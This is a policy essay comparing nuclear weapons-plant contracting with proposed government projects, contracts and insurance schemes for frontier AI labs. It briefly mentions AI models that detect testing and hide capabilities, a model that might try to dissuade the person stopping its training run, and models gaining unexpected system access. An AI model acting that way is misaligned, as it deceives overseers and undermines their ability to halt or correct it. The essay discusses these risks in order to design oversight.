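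He thought the government's relationship with the labs might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture with the large cloud companies. He did not expect the government to employ the researchers itself. In a note he called his version "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, because private companies may make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. A contractor's employees assemble warheads at Pantex, but they work in a government plant on government property.

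In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended what Harris and Harris call a "Manhattan Project for AGI". It wanted Congress to fund the project and let the executive branch sign long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. This would be closer to ordinary defence purchasing than to Hanford.

### Allies, vaccines and gradual control

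As an alternative, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership modelled on the F-35 fighter programme between the United States, its democratic allies and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 with subcontractors, and the allied governments share the cost. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, admits that the F-35 programme has become notorious for delays and overspending.

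The allies would bring money, along with capabilities that the United States lacks. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML supplies an essential part of the chip industry. Belfield thinks companies would help willingly in a partnership that let them profit, whereas a state takeover would face lawsuits and, if the government paid the market price, cost trillions of dollars.

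Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five of them, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. A national project would be the most secure, but also the most open to misuse and the most likely to provoke rivals. He presents these rankings as a contribution to a debate he does not expect to settle.

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines in 2020, is another possible model. The government funded trials and manufacturing and ordered doses in advance, while competing drug companies developed and made the vaccines. A similar AI programme might pay several labs to meet security standards or deliver a particular system. The closest precedent in the nuclear programme is the privately owned uranium mills.

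The government could also extend its control gradually, without founding a project. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect it to begin by improving security at AI companies, funding data centres and restricting exports. Some of this was already happening when they wrote. They think it could later back a single developer or bring all frontier development together. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI, and they describe this path as a likely danger.

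| Proposal | Who would own the main assets | Who would do the work | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poneman | The government owns the laboratories, companies own the models | Companies, at laboratories that contractors run | Government and companies |
| Harris and Harris | Undecided | Frontier labs, under the Energy Department | Investors for capabilities, government for security, control and oversight |
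| Situational Awareness | Perhaps a joint venture | Merged labs | Largely Congress |
| US-China Commission | Companies | Companies | Government, through contracts |
| Belfield | A partnership of states and companies | The partnership | States and investors |
| A programme like Warp Speed | Companies | Competing companies | Government, partly in advance |
| Gradual control | Companies | Companies | Mostly companies |

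None of these proposals would put a frontier lab in the position DuPont held at Hanford. Poneman's comes closest because its host laboratories are already GOCO sites, but the AI companies would use the sites without operating them.

The main reason is that the AI companies and their investors have already paid for the data centres and models. In 1946 Congress could give the Commission ownership of the plutonium plants because the government had paid for them. To make a lab a GOCO operator, the government would have to buy the lab's data centres and models or build its own.

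### Objections to a central project

Barnett and Scher mainly object that a national project would race to build something nobody yet knows how to control. They expect it would leave little time for caution and make problems harder to notice. Other countries might see it as a weapons programme, so China might race harder or threaten sabotage, and the dispute could end in war.

They rate the national project as high risk for loss of control, war and a lasting authoritarian regime, but low risk for misuse by terrorists and other outsiders. They rate light regulation, which they consider close to the present situation, as high risk for loss of control and misuse, and medium risk for war and a lasting authoritarian regime. These ratings are their own judgements. They also see one advantage in centralisation, because a government would find it easier to stop one project than several companies.

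Harris and Harris agree that China would notice, because such a large project could not hide its use of electricity. They reply that sabotage is just as likely if private companies build superintelligence. That may be right, but their reply only works against people who assume that somebody will build superintelligence soon, which Barnett and Scher want to prevent.

All of these plans risk concentrating power. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee in charge of a successful project might have more power than any leader in history. Checks on that person would slow the work, and security would limit how many people could know about important decisions. Aschenbrenner argues that private control would be worse, because a company's chief executive could hold the same power without the courts, laws and military traditions that restrain a government. He says he is not confident that a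 government project would be competent.

He also argues that competition would push private labs to neglect safety, while a government with a clear lead could use some of that lead to solve safety problems. Belfield makes the related point that companies, unlike a national or allied project, don't have to bear the wider consequences of what they do.

Hanford is a poor precedent for both arguments, because the government refused General Electric's request for longer cooling times and people living nearby suffered the harm. A government project would remove some of the commercial pressure on the labs, but officials who thought a rival was close behind might put them under just as much pressure.

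### What the government buys from the labs

The existing federal contracts are much more modest than any of these proposals. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies kept their models and sites, and the Pentagon was a customer.

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to the company, officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make it drop these limits. Belfield had described that law as mainly a way to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, which suggests that using it to rewrite a company's terms would have stretched its purpose.

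In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate order against the company.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time and published extracts from it. According to the company, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but may not let them independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. Much of that protection depends on the Pentagon's own policy, which it can change. Outsiders can't tell how the unpublished clauses affect these terms.

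Unlike frontier labs, the weapons contractors could not limit how the government used what they made, because the government owned the warheads. DuPont could leave Hanford, but the plutonium belonged to the government. A frontier lab that became a GOCO operator would probably lose its say over how the government used its models.

The Energy Department's dealings with the labs look more like Poneman's model. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for researchers from the weapons laboratories. A contractor still runs the site, and OpenAI is one of its suppliers. That December the Department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as part of its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI.

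### The voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies' promises are voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making them binding.

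The White House announced more detail after officials met the signatories on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates from its statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It will also announce how it will check that models do not gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways.
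- By 31 January 2027, the companies will have minimum standards for their internal controls. They will also "aim to" have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance.

The controls are company promises as described by the government, and neither side has yet shown that they work. The companies will hire their own auditors, who will therefore be less independent than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

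Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). An auditor with access to a lab's computers could therefore still miss things, regardless of who pays for the audit.

### The Super Intelligence Force

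Five days after the signing, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and critical infrastructure operators, among others. It has 120 days to report, so its report would be due around the beginning of February 2027.

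A US task force will report on the risks of AI and what responsibility the federal government should have for it, according to Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the people at the labs must accept responsibility. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that officials told the Wall Street Journal the task force would leave industry as the main manager of the risks. The task force's charter requires it to look for better ways to respond to incidents using existing powers, so a new government programme seems unlikely.

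According to the Financial Express article *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the force will not itself be a research laboratory. It may continue beyond 120 days, or a government agency may take over its work.

The administration nevertheless describes AI as a race. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Journal. DuPont's president remembered the bomb project in similar terms. In 1942 the government responded to that fear by paying for the plants and taking on the losses, whereas in 2026 it has so far left the spending to private investors. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028 and could still come true, but little that Clayton or Bessent has said supports it.

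The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which will be its main contact with Clayton's. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the department's task force will coordinate investigations and develop guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance measures. The guidance could eventually give the accord's internal controls some legal importance, if prosecutors take them into account.

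### What the new Congress intends

Democrats won control of Congress in November and will take over in January 2027. The outgoing Republican Congress mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress*, which relays a Reuters report, reports that Representative Lori Trahan intends to introduce a bill that would require independent experts to test leading models against safety standards and clarify when companies are liable for harm. It also reports that Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, wants an independent agency with power over AI developers.

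The Ban Superintelligence Act goes much further. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and require labs to get permits from it for "advanced" AI. The department would define "advanced" and have complete access to the labs' data centres. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders back the bill, but more moderate Democrats may not.

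Under this bill, the companies would still own and pay for their models, and the government would act as an outside regulator with power to stop the work. Commercial power reactors have such a regulator, but the weapons plants have never had one.

Some Republicans who are sceptical of the industry might support new rules, according to the Associated Press, but Trump opposes anything that could hold the companies back. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

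## Which parts of the weapons-plant model would fit frontier AI

If the permit bill became law, the labs would remain private companies with an outside regulator. A government that wanted more control could instead hire them as operators, as the Atomic Energy Commission hired General Electric. But several parts of that arrangement depended on conditions that don't hold for AI companies.

| Part | Weapons plants | Frontier labs in late 2026 | Would it carry over? |
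|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The government alone | Thousands of businesses | No |
| Ownership | The state owned the plants and the plutonium | Labs hold the models and own or rent the chips | Only if the state bought them or built its own |
| Bargaining | Firms could refuse or leave | Labs can refuse, but officials can retaliate | Partly |
| Costs | One site worked for one payer | The same chips and models serve everyone | Yes, after a hard argument about shares |
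| Output target | A quantity of plutonium | No agreed unit | No |
| Results | Government property, with some free licences | Commercial products | Perhaps, with a licence for civilian use |
| Outside oversight | None at first, an advisory board from 1988 | Voluntary review under unpublished rules | Yes, if Congress guarantees access |
| Safety standard | Enforceable rules from 1996 | Nobody has written one | For procedures, but not yet for the models |

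### Money and customers

In 1942 only the government wanted plutonium, and it paid for everything. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. At that rate, every two weeks they spend as much as the whole Manhattan Project cost. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the first four companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. Some of this pays for ordinary cloud computing, but even a fraction of it would far exceed the Manhattan Project's budget.

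The labs also have many other customers. Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. The Pentagon contract that the company put at risk was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.6 per cent of that nine-month revenue.

DuPont made plutonium for the government and sold different products to its other customers. An AI lab, however, sells much the same model to an army and a bank, so its work for one can affect its sales to the other. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted in June that nobody abroad would trust an American AI company partly owned by the US government.

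The labs' strong bargaining position may not last. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to cover such commitments. A lab that couldn't pay its bills might welcome a government offer to reimburse its costs, and it would negotiate from a much weaker position than DuPont, which never needed the Hanford contract.

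### Buying a lab

A lab's most valuable property is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Google has its own data centres, but Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. To own a lab like Anthropic the way it owned Hanford, the government would need the weights from one company and the chips from several others.

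The government could seize frontier AI companies. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, explains that the Constitution lets the government take almost any private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". In his simplest example, the government pays $200 million to take control of a company with 100 million shares priced at $2. Anthropic is aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it sells shares to the public, about forty times the cost of the Manhattan Project, but Porcaro thinks the government might be able to pay far less.

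However, the government could buy every ordinary share in Anthropic and still not control the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust elects a majority of the board, and a single share held by the founders' company has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. The government might try to take only the controlling shares, but these carry no right to profits, so a court would have to decide what their votes are worth.

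The government could also own part of an AI lab without running it. Buntz (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* that Trump said in June his team would "look into" companies giving the public a stake. By November the government owned stakes in 40 companies across the economy, and Klaassen (2026) describes these stakes as bids for control in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*. A stake in a lab would give the state a share of its profits. At the weapons plants only the contractor's managers had a financial reason to favour output, but under shared ownership the officials supervising them would have one too.

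Owning the weights would also change how much the government needs the contractor's staff. At Hanford the skilled people worked for DuPont, so Groves was sorry to lose the company. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September. This is the company's own figure and covers only code. But if it is roughly right, a government that owned the model could use it to do much of the contractor's engineering, and might find the company easier to replace.

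### What a lab could refuse

Like DuPont, Anthropic could afford to refuse government work. The UnPopulist's *The Department of Defense Threatens to Appropriate an AI Company* cites a Washington Post report that the company was prepared to lose its Pentagon contract rather than drop its limits on military use.

The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, something it never tried with DuPont. In August a federal court in California rejected one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, though other agencies may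 still buy it. Anthropic has challenged the decision.

The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but thought they didn't matter. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it was enough to make Anthropic a risk that the company trains Claude, builds restrictions into it and could in theory change it through updates. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

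Every lab that trains its own model controls it in the way that worried the judges. Officials who accept their reasoning will want to own the weights, or at least approve each update. The ruling could also discourage labs from raising safety objections, because a lab that refuses to allow a use it considers unsafe also restricts what the government can do.

Officials have other tools. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who sits on the Super Intelligence Force, has threatened uncooperative labs with export controls, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Under the Defense Production Act, the President can make companies accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential materials and services. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that a government could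 use the Act to reserve computing power for its own project, which would effectively ban frontier training elsewhere. It adds that lawyers disagree about whether this would work, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

These powers can force a company to sell or to stop selling, but they can't make its researchers work carefully or stop them from resigning.

### What the government would pay for

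The government reimburses a contractor for costs that are reasonable and belong to the contract. Almost everything DuPont spent at Hanford belonged to the contract, but an AI lab's largest costs are shared across all its customers.

Suppose a lab spends $5 billion training a general model and $200 million adapting it for the government, which then accounts for 3 per cent of its use. The government's bill could be:

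- $200 million, if it pays only for the adaptation;
- $350 million, if it also pays 3 per cent of the cost of the general model;
- $5.2 billion, if the lab persuades officials that it built the model for them.

The two sides would need to agree in advance on a rule for assigning costs. Otherwise the lab would have a reason to assign as much as possible to the customer that reimburses it. The government would also have to check what the lab pays for computing, since Amazon and Google both sell computing to Anthropic and own part of it, and a lab with reimbursed costs would have little reason to bargain with them.

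Cost reimbursement would make it cheaper for a lab to pause. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier. That implies a total of about $19 billion, or nearly $70 million a day, and many of these costs are fixed. A lab that stopped one training run could use some of the idle chips elsewhere, but it would still pay for the rest. Under a reimbursement contract, the government would pay for those idle chips, along with failed experiments and extra safety tests. But this only works if officials approve the budget, as the case of the leaking waste at Rocky Flats showed.

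A production target would be much harder to write for frontier AI. The Commission could ask Hanford for a quantity of plutonium because engineers knew roughly what a reactor would produce. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that researchers don't fully understand how training compute relates to a model's performance, and that new abilities can surprise developers. A target for compute would reward the lab for spending money, and a target for test scores would reward it for training to the test. A delivery date would be easier to define but would reward haste. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the government might do better to pay a flat fee, set no output target and decide at each stage whether to continue.

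The contract would also have to specify who owns the results. Something like Sandia Corporation's free licences might suit a lab, with the government owning any model trained under the contract and the lab free to use the methods in civilian products. Researchers would remember those methods in any case. Under this arrangement, the lab would gain commercially from faster progress on the government's project even if its fee were one dollar. DuPont did not have this incentive because it gave up its patents.

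### Who could check the work

An outside regulator can inspect secret work if its staff have security clearances. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board already inspects the weapons plants, but its recent difficulty getting documents shows that a legal right of access isn't enough when officials don't cooperate.

The government's current reviews of AI models are less open than the Board's inspections. Trump's executive order of 2 June asks, but does not require, developers to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the administration told a handful of companies it would not publish the framework for these reviews. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. In November, PBS News'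 *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the White House also directed a national AI project, the same people could influence both the work and its inspectors, much as at the old Atomic Energy Commission.

A regulator also needs a standard to enforce. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown should happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can do a similar calculation for an AI model. Models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them and might hide what they can do. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports little expectation that anyone can certify a model as safe. Anthropic warns investors that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate.

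In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field most needed. Protocols for auditing AI companies were among the ten most important items, so the field evidently still lacks good ones. Three contributors disclosed that they work for a company that sells such audits, and the research organisation RAND had independent reviewers check the paper.

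Regulation of frontier AI doesn't have to wait for a complete standard. The Department of Energy began enforcing its nuclear safety rules when most of them were still unfinished. An AI regulator could begin with rules on security, record-keeping and reporting accidents, which inspectors can check without understanding how a model works.

Security is probably the easiest part of the weapons-plant model to adopt, because the government can help protect a lab without owning it or setting its targets. Gekker and colleagues argue that states can mount attacks that no single company can defend against. They want the government to share secret intelligence with labs, help vet their staff, and pay for protection that a company couldn't justify commercially. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, also argue that lab security is a national responsibility.

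### Terms for a safer contract

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a project in which the US government controls all development of AGI. She drew on interviews with specialists and takes no position on whether such a project should exist. Some of her features resemble terms that the history of the weapons plants supports, though the evidence for them varies.

#### An outside regulator from the start

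Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a board of technical experts whose approval the project would need before it trained a larger model or used a new one for its own research. The President would nominate members and the Senate would confirm them, as with the Safety Board, but this board's decisions would be binding.

The weapons record supports an outside regulator more strongly than any other term, because self-regulation failed at Rocky Flats and the Safety Board later found hazards that a contractor had overlooked. Starting early also matters, because a court may be unwilling to stop a programme once the country's defence depends on it, as Judge Taylor was with Y-12.

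There is less evidence about how a board with binding powers would perform, because no weapons plant has had one overseeing nuclear safety. The Safety Board has run short of members. If a board whose consent was compulsory did the same, the project would have to stop, or officials would look for a way around the board. Congress should therefore specify that no training run may proceed without the board's approval. Suitable members could also be hard to find. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

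#### Safety in the fee

Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't discuss how to pay the contractor, but experience at the weapons plants suggests that safety should carry most of the weight in any award fee. Rockwell's fee shows the danger of giving safety too little weight, though no one has shown that the later 51 per cent rule reduced accidents.

Withholding fees would probably do even less at an AI lab. Unlike a weapons contractor, a lab has much more to gain from its other customers than from the fee. Suppose a lab has a $500 million fee that depends entirely on safety. If officials withhold a quarter of it when they catch the lab skipping a precaution, and they catch it half the time, the expected loss is $62.5 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, so losing 1 per cent of that to a delay would cost about $170 million.

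A rule that the company could lose its entire fee, or the contract itself, for serious safety failures would have more effect, as would a greater chance of detecting those failures.

#### Protected reporting

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, technical staff would report on a model at regular intervals, whenever the project scaled up its training by a set amount, and whenever the model showed a listed dangerous ability. For urgent warnings she suggests copying CRITIC, the system that American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the President to threats. In its first year CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

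That figure measures whether warnings were delivered, not whether they led to action. Headquarters received warnings about Rocky Flats and did not act on them. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for staff who disagree with their managers handles this problem better. She would copy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, in which a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, must consider the objection. Employees could appeal, and a representative could speak for those who want to stay anonymous.

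Whistleblower law would also need to change. It already protects contractors' staff who report that the public faces a "substantial and specific danger", but an AI researcher may be unable to prove that a danger is substantial or specific. One proposal that Hastings-Woodhouse cites would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

#### Power to stop work

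Under this plan, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run. One designated person would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model in case it tried to dissuade them. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final decision. The President could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse the staff's power to stop a run, and offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause.

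Her main evidence comes from other industries. Toyota lets anyone on a production line stop it, and airlines train junior crew to challenge their captains. The comparison is imperfect because mistakes in those jobs are usually easier to recognise than a dangerous model. The weapons plants provide more direct support. The government overruled General Electric on cooling times at Hanford, and Rockwell ignored a Department employee's objection at Rocky Flats, so both the government and the contractor need the power to stop work.

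Stopping work can be expensive and can turn out to be unnecessary, as the 2004 stoppage at Los Alamos partly did. The contract should protect the contractor's fee when it stops in good faith, or managers will wait until they are certain that stopping is necessary.

The plan would also require the project to pause at set points, such as before training a model, using it internally, or giving it access to more systems. Staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and more than a simple majority of the board would have to accept it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so the project would probably have to stop at some point. It might not stop, though, because officials can loosen a limit, as Colorado did with plutonium in soil.

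#### Auditors, and the features without a precedent

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants an internal auditor with technical expertise, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage. GAO's work at Rocky Flats supports having an auditor who doesn't report to the project's managers. The evidence for a separate risk team is weaker. A 1983 National Research Council report that she cites recommended distinguishing between measuring risks and deciding what to do about them, but did not recommend giving the two jobs to different staff. The team's estimates would also be little more than educated guesses for now.

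Her plan for automated research has no equivalent at the weapons plants, whose products could not take part in research. It would limit how much authority the project could give to AI systems that help to build their successors, and would require closer supervision as those systems speed up the work. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that models could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate" in later models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

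The remaining two features, a group to follow rivals' progress and a project to develop ways of checking treaties, concern the race itself.

### How the contract would change the race

A government contract would end the race between American labs only if the other labs had to join or stop. If they did, Hastings-Woodhouse argues, a single project could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful competitor would overtake it. The labs do worry about being overtaken. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the filing to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize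 the AI Industry*.

If the government hired one lab and left the others alone, the race between labs would probably get worse. The chosen lab would gain money, security and perhaps secret knowledge, as the early atomic contractors did, and the rest would have to catch up without them. Labs would also compete for the contract, presumably by showing how capable their models were. Giving several labs equal contracts would avoid some of this, but the government would then be funding the race.

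The international effect depends largely on how rivals interpret the project. A government that directs and pays for an AI programme can't easily describe it as ordinary business, so other governments may respond as they would to a weapons programme. But they would have a single counterpart to negotiate with. An American president who wanted to slow down could do so with one order, without first persuading several companies and their investors.

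Hanford is a reason not to count on that order. When officials hired DuPont, the rival they feared most was Germany, which surrendered in May 1945. The plant kept running after that original argument for it had gone, and its releases of radioactive iodine peaked that year. The war with Japan, which lasted until August, explains only part of this.

Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants leaders to be able to give up on speed if they learn that they can't build AGI safely. That would be easier if each side could check what the other was doing, so she proposes that one of the national laboratories develop ways to detect large training runs. She would keep this work outside the main project, with looser secrecy rules, so that other countries could take part. Without reliable detection, governments would have to guess at each other's progress. The Green Run in 1949 was an attempt to improve such guesses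 about Soviet plutonium.

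## Indemnifying AI developers

Like DuPont in 1942, a lab running a government AI project would want to know who pays if the project causes a disaster. Proposals for insuring frontier AI usually copy the Price-Anderson Act's rules for commercial power reactors, but a lab under government contract would be in much the same position as a weapons contractor.

### The layers that AI writers borrow

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describe the reactor scheme as three layers. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of an accident's cost, the nuclear power industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government pays the rest. The paper suggests a similar structure for AI catastrophes. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes the same order, with compulsory private insurance, then a shared industry pool, then federal reinsurance,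 which is insurance for the insurers.

This account is slightly wrong about today's power reactors. The law caps the industry's liability at about $16.3 billion, and anything above that depends on a vote in Congress. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) more accurately describe the cap as the most insurance available to the industry, and point out that capping liability does not limit the damage.

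When the scheme began, reactor owners had to buy private cover of $50 million to $65 million, and the government, through the Atomic Energy Commission, guaranteed payment of damages above that, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026). The industry pool gradually replaced this guarantee after 1975. An AI scheme could similarly begin with public money and move towards private money, but only if the law set a timetable.

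### Trout's proposals and later versions

Cristian Trout, who now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, has written the most detailed proposals. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) covers disasters that insurers could still pay for. Under its proposal, a frontier developer would be liable for any event that caused, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe, and victims would not have to prove negligence. They could sue only the developer, not its suppliers or customers.

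Trout would cap this liability and make insurance compulsory. Bankruptcy already limits a company's liability in practice, so a cap need not make developers more careless if it is set well above what they could pay themselves, as he proposes. He doubts that raising it much beyond $200 billion would make anyone more careful. He also expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the risks, and insurance premiums would make them pay something for those risks in advance.

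Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government indemnify developers against larger losses and charge them a fee for each training run above a certain size. He criticises the fees that reactor owners paid for the government's indemnity. These depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an operator could not lower its fee by running its reactor more safely.

Suppose experts put the chance that a training run leads to a $30 billion disaster at one in a thousand. A fee equal to the expected loss would be $30 million, so a precaution that halved the risk would save the developer $15 million, which could pay for a good deal of testing. But the fee would add only 0.6 per cent to the cost of a $5 billion training run, so it would seldom deter a developer from starting one.

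To estimate the risks, Trout would survey experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30 per cent choose an answer that the group expected 15 per cent to choose, everyone who chose it scores the natural logarithm of 30/15, or about 0.69. Because developers have a reason to report low risks, Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee and surveying far more independent experts than developers.

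The method rewards experts for answering honestly, but they can still all be wrong about a disaster that has never happened. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

He would spend part of the fees on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with several backers. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, it receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing.

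Later proposals rely more on the labs insuring one another. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) wants the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover each for named catastrophes. He would bar them from using their own insurance subsidiaries, which would do little to restrain their parent companies. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse this business, so he wants the government to encourage the labs to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, the government would make insurance companies provide the cover jointly. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist argue that a mutual would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research.

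A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes making frontier firms jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot pay for. Each firm would then have a financial reason to watch the others. A Lawfare article on the same idea compares it to the associations of insurers that step in when one insurer fails.

| Proposal | Who pays first | Who pays next | Who pays for the largest losses |
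|---|---|---|---|
| Trout, both 2024 papers | The developer's insurer | The developer, up to the cap | Government, which collects fees |
| Trout, 2025 | A mutual or joint insurer, at least $2 billion | Not specified | Perhaps a government backstop |
| Trout and colleagues | Private insurers | A mutual and investors in catastrophe bonds | Government, with conditions |
| Stetler | Private insurers | An industry pool | Government, as reinsurer |
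| Oxford Law Blogs | The firm responsible | The other frontier firms | Not specified |

### The half that nobody borrows

None of these proposals appears to consider Price-Anderson's contractor provisions, under which a weapons contractor pays no premium and no share of the loss. Tran comes closest, finding that few scholars want the state to underwrite AI compensation entirely, except where governments are deeply involved in the risky activity or benefit directly from it. Her examples include public-private partnerships and state-led use of AI. A government programme run by a lab under contract would clearly fall within this exception.

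The omission is understandable, because most of these writers have in mind companies that sell AI to the public, but it hides a problem with their main remedy. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government usually reimburses the contractor's insurance premiums. Charging a contractor a $30 million premium and then reimbursing it would move money between two federal accounts and give the contractor no reason to be careful. A premium would affect the lab's decisions only if the contract made the lab pay it out of its fee or the income from its other business.

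### One loss of $30 billion

The table follows a nuclear accident that causes $30 billion of damage through both halves of the Act, at the latest limits.

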